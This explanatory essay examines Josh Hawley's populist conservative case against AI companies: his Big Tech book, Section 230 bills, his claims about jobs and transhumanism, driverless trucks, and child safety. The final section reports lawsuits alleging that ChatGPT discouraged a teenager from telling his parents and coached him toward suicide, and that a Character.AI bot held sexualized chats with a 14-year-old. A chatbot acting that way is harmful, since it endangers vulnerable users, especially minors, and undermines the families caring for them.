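# Josh Hawley's populist conservative case against AI companies, and the Republican split over AI

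## Who Josh Hawley is and what he argued about technology companies before AI

Josh Hawley is a Republican who has represented Missouri in the United States Senate since January 2019. Hawley, who is 46, grew up in the small town of Lexington, Missouri, studied history at Stanford and law at Yale, and clerked for Chief Justice John Roberts. As Missouri's attorney general from 2017 to 2019, he opened an investigation of Google and subpoenaed Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' personal data. He chairs the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that in 2025 took up harms to children from chatbots. Many Americans know him as the first senator to announce an objection to certifying Joe Biden's 2020 victory. He voted for an objection on January 6, 2021, after rioters had stormed the Capitol.

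In 2025 and 2026 Hawley became one of the loudest Republican critics of artificial intelligence. He argues that AI companies threaten workers, children and families, and that his party has to choose between those companies and the common man, his term for ordinary working citizens. In his view, the American republic rests on their worth and liberty. He had developed most of this argument by 2021 against Google, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Apple, which he calls Big Tech.

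### A conservative case against large companies

Hawley belongs to national conservatism, a movement on the American right that puts nation, family and religion ahead of free markets and holds a yearly conference called NatCon. This departs from the view most Republicans had held for decades, that markets protect freedom and government threatens it. They believed that a company usually grows large because it pleases its customers, and that government efforts to shrink it do more harm than the company would. A national conservative can agree that the customers are pleased and still object to what has happened to their towns and families.

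Hawley gave an early version of this argument at NatCon in July 2019, six months into his Senate term. In *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019), he said the main divide in American politics was between "cosmopolitan" elites and what he called the great American middle. He said the elites run businesses and universities in the United States but are loyal first to a global community. In his account, they favor more trade, more immigration and freer movement of capital, and they look down on place, nation and religious faith. He blamed the left for degrading a common identity and the right for promising that the market would eventually put everything right.

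Hawley's claim about work is the part of that speech most relevant to his later quarrel with AI companies. He argued that citizenship requires independence, meaning the power to provide for a family, take part in a community and make one's own decisions, and that independence requires a job, preferably near home. He concluded that a republic needs a "republican economy", and that neither growth nor rising share prices can substitute for it. He asserted more of this argument than he demonstrated, and said only "maybe" about the link between lost jobs and falling marriage rates. He barely discussed technology companies, mentioning Silicon Valley once, alongside Wall Street and Hollywood, as a place where the cosmopolitan economy does produce jobs.

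By 2023 he was putting more of the blame on his own side. Hawley (2023), in *Hawley Delivers Speech at the Heritage Foundation Leadership Summit*, told an audience at a major conservative think tank that Republicans had helped to steal the strength of working people. He argued that employers once had to respect workers' views because factories and farms could not run without them. In his account, employers lost that respect when trade deals, immigration and corporate mergers made them less dependent on those workers. Hawley was explaining why companies felt free to impose progressive politics on their employees, but much the same reasoning would apply to a machine that does the employee's job.

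### The argument of *The Tyranny of Big Tech*

Simon & Schuster cancelled its contract for Hawley's *The Tyranny of Big Tech* the day after the Capitol riot, and the conservative publisher Regnery released the book that May. The opening chapters cover history because Hawley's complaint against Google and Facebook depends on an older dispute about what liberty is (Hawley, 2021).

In the republican tradition, as Hawley describes it, people are free when they govern themselves and share in governing their community. Concentrated private wealth endangers that freedom even if it never raises prices. The rival view defines freedom as individual choice, so a corporation that gives people more choices hardly threatens it. Hawley presents the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of railroad and oil fortunes, and the years after it as a contest between these two ideas. Theodore Roosevelt, his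 champion of the republican view, confronted the banker J. P. Morgan in the White House in 1902 and sued Morgan's railroad combination, the Northern Securities Company. Woodrow Wilson, who won the presidency in 1912, represents the rival view. In Hawley's telling, the country under Wilson accepted the giant corporation in exchange for supervision by experts, and the common man lost his say to a professional class.

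Hawley calls that settlement "corporate liberalism". In a passage reproduced in Common Dreams' *Josh Hawley Throws Challenge Big Tech and Left* (2021), he describes it as "a political economy of aristocracy" and the battle against Big Tech as a battle to break its hold. On his premises, better privacy rules would not be enough, because the companies would still be too large even if they behaved well.

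The second half of the book turns to how the companies make money. *Strong Medicine on Big Tech*, a critic's piece in Law & Liberty, explains this part of the argument most clearly and describes it as Hawley's key insight. A platform gives its product away to attract users, records what they do, and sells advertisers targeted access to them. Accurate targeting takes a lot of data, which must be recent because someone who was shopping last month may already have bought. The company therefore needs people to keep coming back, so it builds in notification badges, autoplay, endless scrolling and feeds that favor outrage. On this account, the revenue comes from surveillance and addiction, and no company will give them up voluntarily. The same need for scale pushes companies to drive out their competitors, which lets Hawley treat teenage depression and antitrust violations as parts of one problem.

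Hawley also accuses Facebook, Twitter and Google of censoring conservative opinion, and argues that citizens who cannot see the news cannot govern themselves. *Taking a Big Stick to Big Tech*, a review in the conservative quarterly Claremont Review of Books, treats this as the gravest of the dangers and the chapter on it as one of the book's best. *Josh Hawley GOP's Fake War Big Tech*, a critique from the left in The New Republic, calls it the weakest part of the book. Moderators also remove gore and child abuse, and most platforms would be close to unusable if they didn't. Hawley relies on a pseudonymous Facebook whistleblower and on a widely discredited study claiming that Google's search suggestions had shifted millions of votes.

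Hawley also denies that the companies won their position in a free market. Amazon avoided collecting sales tax in many states for years and received subsidized postal rates. Above all, the companies had Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Hawley calls this protection a subsidy. The argument is useful to a Republican because withdrawing a privilege sounds much less like interference than imposing a rule.

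Hawley would also have courts stop judging monopolies mainly by whether consumers pay more, move antitrust enforcement from the Federal Trade Commission to the Justice Department, and bar dominant firms from buying other technology companies. He wants a version of the Glass-Steagall Act, which once separated commercial from investment banking, to make companies choose between running a platform and selling their own goods on it. *A Trust-Busting Agenda for the 21st Century*, from his Senate office, presents a bill along these lines, with Amazon as the example. Under his proposals, companies that use people's data to target advertisements would lose Section 230 protection. Users could refuse tracking, demand deletion of their data, and sue platforms for censorship or bad faith. The minimum age for opening a social media account would rise from 13 to 16.

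### What reviewers objected to

The book's history drew the most criticism, much of it from conservatives. The Claremont Review of Books reviewer points out that Roosevelt did not oppose big companies as such. Roosevelt brought a few famous suits, came to doubt that breaking companies up worked, and after 1904 pressed for a federal bureau to regulate them. Gilad Edelman, whose review in *Wired* is quoted at length in the Cato Institute's *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, adds that Morgan helped pay for Roosevelt's 1904 campaign and that Wilson was the real anti-monopoly candidate of 1912. Hawley's own earlier writing also conflicts with the book's history. Jonathan Askonas, a political scientist who reviewed the book sympathetically for American Compass, quotes Hawley's 2008 biography of Roosevelt, which describes a president who thought business combinations natural and had little sympathy for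 the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute.

If Roosevelt preferred to leave giant companies intact and have officials supervise them, then the book's hero favored something close to the arrangement that Hawley condemns as corporate liberalism. But the case against concentrated power does not depend on Roosevelt. The Claremont reviewer rejects nearly all of the book's history and still wants the companies broken up. The review recommends William Howard Taft as a better model because he started more antitrust suits in one term than Roosevelt did in almost two.

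Askonas also doubts the comparison of scale. John D. Rockefeller at his height was four times as rich as Jeff Bezos was in 2021, and a congressional committee calculated in 1913 that Morgan's bankers sat on the boards of companies making up 85% of the New York Stock Exchange's value. He explains that the book is really about who controls information, and defends it as a political statement meant to win conservatives back to republicanism, "even if it means fudging the footnotes". This reading is generous, and is about the closest any reviewer has come to defending Hawley's history.

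The reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Hawley's changes to Section 230 would probably make Big Tech bigger, because Google and Facebook can hire the lawyers and engineers to cope with them and smaller competitors cannot. He also denies that any of the companies is a monopoly. That denial looks weaker since April 2025, when a federal judge found Google liable for antitrust violations in its advertising business. The ruling does not undercut his argument about Section 230, and similar reasoning appears in the dispute over AI.

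The Law & Liberty reviewer preferred to wait, calling Hawley's proposals "untested and dangerous" and pointing to new rivals such as Signal and Parler. But Apple had removed Parler from its app store a few months earlier, which is the sort of conduct Hawley was complaining about.

From the other direction, the critic in The New Republic noticed that the book, though devoted to the common man, proposed nothing on strengthening unions or raising corporate taxes. Hawley has since taken some action on unions. According to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026), he visited the autoworkers' picket line in 2023 and has worked with Democrat Cory Booker on the Faster Labor Contracts Act.

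### From social media to AI

Hawley's first AI bill applied the argument in his book's Section 230 chapter to chatbots. On June 14, 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would remove Section 230 immunity in civil claims and criminal charges involving the use or provision of generative AI, which produces text or images. In his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), Hawley argued that Congress had already made the mistake of giving social media this immunity. His office used deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as its example. A week earlier he had told Axios, in *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* (2023), that he expected rich companies to "circle the wagons" against AI rules, as they had against rules for social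 media.

It was unclear whether Section 230 immunity covered chatbots in the first place. The law protects a service from liability for information that someone else provides, and a chatbot composes its own answers. *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023), by lawyers at the firm Proskauer, treated the question as open. In *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* (2023), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ronald Bailey argued that chatbots were covered. He took up an argument by Jess Miers of the trade group Chamber of Progress that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it produces nothing until a user prompts it. He also argued that two senators would not bother to strip the protection if it didn't already apply. But legislators also write bills to settle doubtful points, and Hawley's office used both "clarify" and "strips"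 in the same announcement.

Bailey worried that small developers could not survive the lawsuits that Section 230 normally keeps out of court. He would hold the user responsible, as a New York judge had done with two lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. This approach works for lawyers, who have a duty to check their citations, but it is harder to apply to a 13-year-old or to a deepfake victim who never used the product.

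Robby Soave had made the free-speech objection in *Reason* two weeks before the bill appeared, in response to a Fox News interview in which Hawley said he feared AI's power to manipulate opinion. In *Josh Hawley Wants the Government To Silence A.I*, Soave (2023) argued that liability for misinformation would invite constant litigation over a term nobody can define, and that more liability generally leads companies to suppress more speech. He thought Hawley was contradicting himself by complaining that platforms remove too much while proposing to give them a reason to remove more.

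The contradiction is real for social media, where the easiest way to guard against a lawsuit is to delete the post. AI companies would likely respond by making their chatbots refuse more questions. How many they refused would depend on what people could successfully sue for. Even without immunity, a plaintiff would still need a claim under some other law, and the First Amendment would still protect much of what a chatbot produces. Soave's objection is therefore strongest against suits over misinformation and weak against suits over harms such as a product encouraging a child to self-harm, which Hawley later turned to.

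Hawley tried to pass the bill on December 13, 2023, by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. A coalition had already written to Senate leaders to oppose it. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the conservative Americans for Prosperity among the signers, who thought the bill threatened free expression and innovation. On the floor, Hawley said the bill would break up a "Big Government, Big Tech cartel" and let parents go to court on the same terms as anyone else, according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Only Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican, objected. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*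 (2023) reports that Cruz agreed Section 230 was too broad but wanted committee review and warned that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation.

Hawley made his next notable statement on AI to a friendlier audience on April 2, 2025, at the Little Tech Competition Summit in Washington. The startup investor Y Combinator had organized the event for small companies that want the large ones restrained. The speakers included Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. According to Axios' *A peek inside the left and right's shaky antitrust coalition* (2025), they were divided because most Republicans still distrusted new antitrust laws, and Khan doubted that anyone could restrain monopolies while dismantling the agencies that police them. Hawley proposed a test for AI policy in remarks published as *Hawley Calls for 'Liberty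 and Prosperity-Enhancing' Future at Tech Conference* (2025). He said politicians should be able to tell the middle class and blue-collar workers "honestly" that the technology would be good for them and their families, and at that point he still spoke as though AI might meet this standard.

Four weeks later, Hawley repeated all his earlier charges in *Break Up Big Tech Behemoths to Reclaim American Freedom* (2025). He demanded antitrust enforcement "to the hilt" and called for letting people sue if platforms censored them and letting parents sue if predators reached their children online. He carried his arguments about concentrated power, harm to children and the right to sue into his case against AI companies with little change. He went further on lawsuits at Vanderbilt University that September, telling a student that when "the little guy" takes on Big Tech, the company should pay the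 attorney's fees, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Dialogue Vanderbilt and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator host Senator Josh Hawley* (2025).

Censorship became less central to Hawley's case against technology companies. One likely reason is that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and made it welcoming to conservatives, which weakened the complaint. Another is that a parent suing over a chatbot does not need to allege censorship.

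Hawley had treated work as the basis of citizenship since 2019, but at first he accused trade negotiators and multinational corporations of destroying it. By June 2026 he was accusing "AI cheerleaders" of wanting to replace every job they could with an algorithm, as Axios reported, and backing the Teamsters' demand for a law to keep driverless trucks from replacing commercial drivers. He had also begun to make a claim about motive, saying in his 2025 NatCon speech that the pursuit of AI is driven by transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.

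## The case that AI threatens working people

Hawley made the claim about transhumanism on September 4, 2025, at that year's NatCon in Washington, in a speech that joined it to his older argument about work. Hawley opened with Gilgamesh, the mythical king of Uruk, who searches for a plant that restores youth, finds it, and loses it to a serpent. The king goes home mortal. Hawley took the moral to be that human dignity depends on human limits, and he said the "tech barons of Silicon Valley" had taken up the same quest. His argument runs as follows:

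1. The American republic rests on the worth and the liberty of the common man.
2. Transhumanism denies his worth, because it has no place for people who live by their bodies, such as farmers and construction workers.
3. AI, as companies now build it, threatens his liberty, because it gives more power to people who already have the most and takes work from everyone else.
4. AI advances transhumanist goals, whatever the people who build it believe.
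5. Therefore "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist."

He drew four demands from this. The country should guarantee every American the right to pursue a vocation, meaning work that lets a person provide for a family and live independently. To that end, it should reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, making contracts, acting as a legal agent and advising on critical medical treatment. Americans should own their data and be able to sue companies that use it, and Congress should repeal Section 230 outright. Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and the government should inspect the most advanced AI systems. Congress should also leave the states free to act, which the state-law moratorium would have prevented.

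Hawley's critics on the right could accept most of what he says about the common man, but the weight he puts on having a job is easier to dispute. He said that a man who cannot work "is a man who is not free." Taken literally, this makes retired people and full-time parents unfree, which he can't intend. He seems to mean that people who rely on someone else's goodwill for their living cannot easily defy that person. But employees rely on their employers too. Earlier republicans solved this problem with ownership, and the Homestead Act of 1862, which Hawley praises, gave settlers 160 acres of land rather than a job. His support for unions partly addresses the problem, since a union makes a worker harder to dismiss.

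### Whether the argument needs transhumanism

Nearly all of Hawley's evidence about transhumanism comes from Julian Huxley, the British biologist and eugenicist who popularized the word in 1957. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley reads this as an admission that an elite would lead and the rest would be left behind. Huxley's essay does not support that reading, since it also says that the human species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Hawley also treats Huxley's remark that ugly towns are immoral as contempt for the people living in them, when Huxley was asking for better towns. Hawley's suspicion does have some basis, because Huxley supported eugenics and wanted "quality of people, not mere quantity".

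Some AI developers hold transhumanist views. Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that people will merge with machines, joined Google in 2012. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written about such a merger and invested in a company that aims to lengthen life, and Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers. Transhumanism and AI are also linked by their ideas. Farman (2022) explains in *Transhumanism* that the movement's core argument is that the mind can be reduced to information, and a mind made of information might run on a machine. Critics on the left have made a similar connection. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru put transhumanism first in TESCREAL, their acronym for a cluster of Silicon Valley beliefs.

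None of this shows that most AI developers are transhumanists, and Hawley named no living transhumanist. Transhumanism also does not require contempt for ordinary people. A critique quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010) describes most transhumanists as liberal democrats, but warns that their belief in human perfectibility and government by reason can also justify technocratic rule. Cannon (2024), a transhumanist, responds in *A False Account of Transhumanism* to the charge that the movement is a "death cult", and finds it ironic that the charge so often comes from people who hope for an immaterial heaven.

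Hawley's argument about work does not depend on whether the people building AI have transhumanist motives. A dispatcher who loses a job to software is harmed just as much whatever the programmer's motive. Hawley came close to admitting this when he said that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". The motive matters mainly to his conclusion. If transhumanists are building AI to replace the common man, one side has to win. If companies are building it to make money, lawmakers can change what is profitable, and Hawley's own demands assume that they can. Later in the speech, he said that the future he feared was "only one possible future".

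### The evidence on jobs

The forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years came from one executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two months after the speech, Hawley said in a statement published by Senator Warner's office (2025) that "experts project" AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in five years, a figure Amodei had also given. Amodei knows the technology well, but he also sells it, and predicting that it will do the work of millions is useful to him as a seller.

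Hawley chose more cautious evidence in 2026. His essay in the religious journal *First Things*, *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, cites a report in *The Economist* that nearly one in five American workers thinks AI or automation is likely to replace them. It also cites a warning from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that "we may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement", and an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect about 40% of jobs worldwide. The first figure measures workers' expectations rather than job losses, and the IMF's 40% includes many jobs that AI may make more productive. Only the St. Louis bank's tentative warning concerns job losses that may already have begun.

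Studies of actual employment are mixed. Stanford economists who examined payroll records in 2025 found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The Budget Lab at Yale studied the whole labor market that year and found no discernible disruption. Both findings can be right, because young workers in a few occupations make up a small share of the workforce. The evidence gives Hawley some support on entry-level jobs, but the measured decline is far smaller than half.

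The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't Panic* (2026), a free-market reply to such forecasts, points out that AI's effect on total employment is hard to isolate. It cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 40% of employers expected to be able to cut staff with AI. The survey also predicted that AI and related technology would create 11 million jobs and replace 9 million. These are employers' expectations, and no more certain than Amodei's. Even if they are correct, a net gain of 2 million jobs would not help displaced workers who lacked the skills for the new jobs or lived too far from them.

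Hawley said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers, along with Uber, taxi and delivery drivers, out of work "near instantly". His number is about right by the trucking industry's count of 3.6 million professional drivers, though federal statistics put drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks at about 2.2 million. But he is wrong about the speed. Aurora, one of the leading developers of driverless trucks, had a fleet of about 100 in June 2026 and hoped for 200 by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks may take the wheel, but what about the jobs?* (2026). FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that a month later a manufacturing partner aimed to be producing Aurora-equipped trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. If each truck did the work of three drivers, a year's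 production at that rate would replace 3,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of the truckers Hawley counted.

Production could grow quickly, and Aurora has competitors. But even the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, reject Hawley's timing. Cole Scandaglia, a Teamsters official, told senators in June 2026 that hundreds of thousands of people would not lose their jobs "next week", Land Line reports. He thought the danger would come later, once employers could eliminate most of their labor costs, because he saw nothing in history to suggest they would choose not to.

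### Objections from the right

The day after the speech, Pethokoukis (2025), an economic commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, answered it in *Luddite's lament* with Hawley's own words from a 2019 op-ed. Hawley had complained that American innovation had dwindled to smartphones and social media, and had called for a return to curing diseases, transforming travel and reaching the stars. Pethokoukis replied that AI might now help with all three. Nothing in Hawley's four demands would stop a laboratory from using AI to find a drug. But he wants only humans to drive, which would rule out self-driving, the most obvious way for AI to transform travel.

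In a later piece for Faster, Please!, *How to give a commencement speech about AI without getting booed*, Pethokoukis points to what happened after the internet arrived. It led to 65,000 jobs for social media managers and 200,000 for information-security analysts, and e-commerce created unexpected work for warehouse staff and delivery drivers. Real wages of typical workers rose 45% between 1990 and 2019. This is good evidence against the idea that technology must impoverish workers. But the gain is about 1.3% a year, averaged over people who prospered and people who did not. Delivery driving is also among the jobs Hawley expects self-driving vehicles to take.

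In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, an op-ed for The Free Press, Hawley (2026) concedes that the economy "is not zero-sum" and that automation in one field may open up work in another. But he argues that "transitions are not free", and that the people they hurt often cannot follow the new investment to another industry or region. This is a much better argument than his 2025 one, which depicted the jobs AI would create as sweeping floors at a data center. It also supports a narrower remedy, because helping people through the transition does not require banning the technology.

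The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia* objects from a more nationalist position. It calls transhumanism a fringe notion that Hawley has built up because his populism needs an enemy, as conservatives once had communism. It accepts his proposals on data and children but rejects limits on automation. It argues that fruit-picking robots and code-writing software would let the country do without migrant labor, and that limits would help China, left-leaning unions, and employers who want more immigration.

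The charge of exaggeration is fair. Hawley ended his warning about jobs with a caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans rule the rest, and he never explained how chatbots and driverless trucks would lead to it. He has a better answer on migrant labor. His 2023 complaint that immigration frees employers from depending on their workers applies equally to fruit-picking robots. The American Conservative wants to protect workers from foreign competitors but not from machines, and people who lose their jobs may not care which of the two replaced them. Hawley offers little on China beyond the hope, in the op-ed, that the country can lead in technology "while preserving our values".

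### The covenant and the tool

Neither the op-ed nor the First Things essay contains the word "transhumanism". By 2026 Hawley had centered his argument on a Puritan covenant. He presented the idea in an April lecture at a Baptist seminary in Kentucky, which Baptist News Global covered, and again in June at a gala of American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to put workers first. According to American Compass, the audience included the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and senior aides to Vice President JD Vance. Hawley makes the argument at length in the First Things essay.

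Hawley writes that the settlers who sailed to Massachusetts on the *Arbella* in 1630 pledged to live freely under God's law. Their leader, John Winthrop, distinguished two kinds of liberty. One, which Hawley calls license, is the freedom to do whatever one likes, and it lets the strong oppress the weak. The other is the freedom to do what is "good, just, and honest". Hawley places the Homestead Act, the eight-hour day and the end of child labor in the second tradition because he believes that in each case Americans put people before money. He argues that AI can serve either kind of liberty and that the companies have chosen license.

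Winthrop is an awkward authority for this argument. He drew the distinction in a 1645 speech defending the power of magistrates, and said that people exercise true liberty in subjection to authority. His sermon on the covenant begins by declaring that God has arranged for some people always to be rich and others poor. Hawley credits the Puritans with leaving behind a world in which "the prince was born to rule, the peasant born to work". As with Roosevelt in the 2021 book, the history is weaker than the moral claim it is supposed to support. A reader can agree that freedom should not include a license to harm the weak without accepting that America began with the Puritans aboard the *Arbella*.

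Hawley describes the economic result as a country "in the shape of a K", with investors, founders and engineers rising along the upper arm while truck drivers, paralegals and recent graduates fall along the lower one. He gives no income figures for either group, and engineers may not belong on the upper arm, since AI systems are particularly good at writing code. Still, the image helps explain how a technology could raise national income and leave many people worse off.

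Hawley also writes in the essay that AI "is not inherently anything. It is a tool". This seems to be a retreat from his 2025 speech, in which he said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its makers believed. He then writes that AI, "left to itself", will "choose the appetite", which no tool can do. The two statements are consistent if "left to itself" means left to the companies that own it. That reading is also consistent with the 2025 speech, where he criticized AI "as it's currently going". But then his complaint is about owners and incentives, and he would have to drop his talk of a revolution that cannot coexist with America.

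Brad Littlejohn of American Compass had already described AI better in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, which discussed the NatCon speech. He called "AI is just a tool" a "tired and unhelpful cliché" and described AI instead as a technology that people can, for now, still steer. That leaves room for the possibility that some products are designed to favor a particular outcome. A truck built without a driver's seat, for example, has no place for a human driver.

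### Universal basic income

Some technology leaders propose universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as an answer to mass unemployment. Hawley rejects it because he thinks work also gives people a place in a community and the sense of having earned it. "Pay a man to do nothing," he argues, "and you have not solved his problem." *Josh Hawley, AI, and the Public Good*, a sympathetic Christian commentary by Stonestreet and Padgett, singles out this part of the essay for its point that work is about more than wages.

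The objection is a good one against a check meant to fully replace a job, but it is weaker against basic income itself, because people keep the payment when they work. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, a modest drop, but the trial could not show what people would do if AI had taken most of the jobs.

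If it had, Hawley would have to rely on laws that reserve work for humans, and it is unclear whether such work would still be a vocation in his sense. New Jersey forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline, which keeps attendants employed. An attendant may value the wage and the company of customers, but it is harder to say the job gives the dignity Hawley describes when everyone knows it exists because of the ban.

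### Self-driving trucks

Hawley applies his rule most plainly to trucks. In *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025), he says his goal is that any AI in driving "aids human workers, but doesn't replace them". Axios reported that he also called for workers to have "rights over AI in the workplace" when he addressed the Teamsters' convention in June 2026. The excerpts his office published in *Hawley Addresses Teamsters Convention* (2026) do not mention AI or trucks, but in them he says that no amount of profit justifies "treating workers like they're disposable".

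Hawley's rule is easy to apply to trucks. Automatic emergency braking helps a driver, and the Teamsters support it in heavy trucks. A truck that carries freight with nobody in the cab replaces the driver, so Hawley would forbid it. Scandaglia's written testimony (2026) includes a harder case from the railroads. Some companies require engineers to use Trip Optimizer, software similar to cruise control, for as much as 95% of a trip, and may discipline an engineer who overrides it too much. The engineer keeps the job but makes fewer decisions, and may lack practice when the system fails. Hawley's rule would allow this if it is read as a ban on replacing workers, but rights over AI at work might not, especially if workers could negotiate over new technology through their union, as Scandaglia prefers.

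Tools meant to help workers can also replace them without anyone intending it. If software lets one driver do the work of two, a company needs half as many drivers unless it has more freight to move. Spear (2026), who heads the American Trucking Associations, testified that he expects trucks to carry another 2.7 billion tons a year within a decade, on top of 11.4 billion now. That is an increase of about 24%, enough to absorb a fair amount of automation before any driver lost work. He predicts "an evolution—not an elimination" of the job.

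Employers have long complained of a driver shortage, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Congress clearing road for autonomous trucking* argues that freight is outgrowing the workforce. A shortage would make Hawley's ban costly and reduce the harm he fears. But employers can ease a shortage by paying more, and Spear's testimony also describes a freight recession lasting several years, when demand for drivers would normally be weak. In CCJ's *Trucking issues ultimatum to Congress*, Spear promises that automation up to Level 4 will keep a driver in the loop. But a Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within set conditions, so companies would decide whether to keep one.

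Hawley has a weaker answer on safety. He has called autonomous vehicles unsafe, but the R Street Institute's *D.C. Republicans cast principles aside for stone age neo-Luddism* cites research by the insurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's robotaxis over 25 million miles than for human drivers. This does not settle whether driverless freight is safe, because driving a loaded truck at highway speed is different from driving a robotaxi on city streets. But if driverless trucks prove much safer, his rule would preserve jobs while allowing deaths that could have been prevented, and arguing that work matters more than profit would not answer that objection.

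Meanwhile, companies are going ahead with autonomous trucks. In August 2026, California gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test them, days after the Teamsters sued to overturn the rules that allowed the permits (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### What the Job Impacts Clarity Act would require

Hawley's main bill on jobs is far milder than a ban. Hawley and Warner (2025), in *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Mark Warner, the co-sponsor, is a Democrat from Virginia. Each report would give the number of people the employer had:

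- laid off, where the layoff was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their work
- hired because of AI
- begun retraining, or helped to retrain, because of AI

It would also count recently filled jobs that the employer had decided to leave empty because of AI. The department would publish the figures within 60 days of the quarter's end and analyze the net effect twice a year. The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which private companies to include.

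The bill sets no penalty for failing to report and does not define "substantially due". A company that feared bad publicity could blame a layoff on weak sales, while one that wanted to impress investors could credit AI. The count would also miss some of the losses Hawley worries about most. If a driverless freight company took a trucking firm's customers, the firm could truthfully blame poor business for laying off its drivers. An employer that never opened a position for a new graduate would have nothing to report. The bill would also count the jobs AI creates, so the results could weaken Hawley's case as easily as support it.

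## The case that AI companies harm children and burden families

Hawley wants prosecutors involved when a chatbot harms a child, while his jobs bill would make companies report the workers they replace. In his June 2026 op-ed, he called "your child's bedroom" the most dangerous frontier of AI, ahead of the boardroom and the battlefield. According to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, he became more convinced that Congress must regulate AI after talking to parents whose children were harmed after using chatbots. He told Axios that Republicans should rally around protecting children and keeping data centers from raising electricity bills.

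The case about children is also the easiest one for Hawley to make to other Republicans. They can defend most products by saying that customers know their own interests, but few would say that about a 14-year-old.

### How the argument works

In Hawley's account, a teenager opens a chatbot for homework, starts confiding in it, and grows attached. Some chatbots have then encouraged self-harm or talked about sex. Hawley says such conversations are too often "part of the business strategy", because engagement brings in revenue. He concludes that tech companies "won't change unless the law forces them to change".

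Hawley's point about revenue comes from his 2021 book, where he made it about advertising, and it applies less well to chatbots. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns no more from an extra conversation and has to pay for the computing. But these companies also need to show investors that their audience is growing, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

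### The Raine and Garcia cases

Hawley relies most on two families who testified before his subcommittee in September 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and coached him in ending his life. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also claim that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it would be good evidence for Hawley's view that the companies could prevent such harm and decide not to.

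OpenAI denies that its product caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote, since it could have recommended a crisis line many times and still given dangerous answers.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after sexualized conversations with a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024, but no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle to settle her case and several others, and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court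 dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026).

The Raine case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a California judge grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Eight state attorneys general filed complaints against OpenAI on October 14, after Florida filed a similar one in June (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Private plaintiffs sued the same week, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of them, says one case concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

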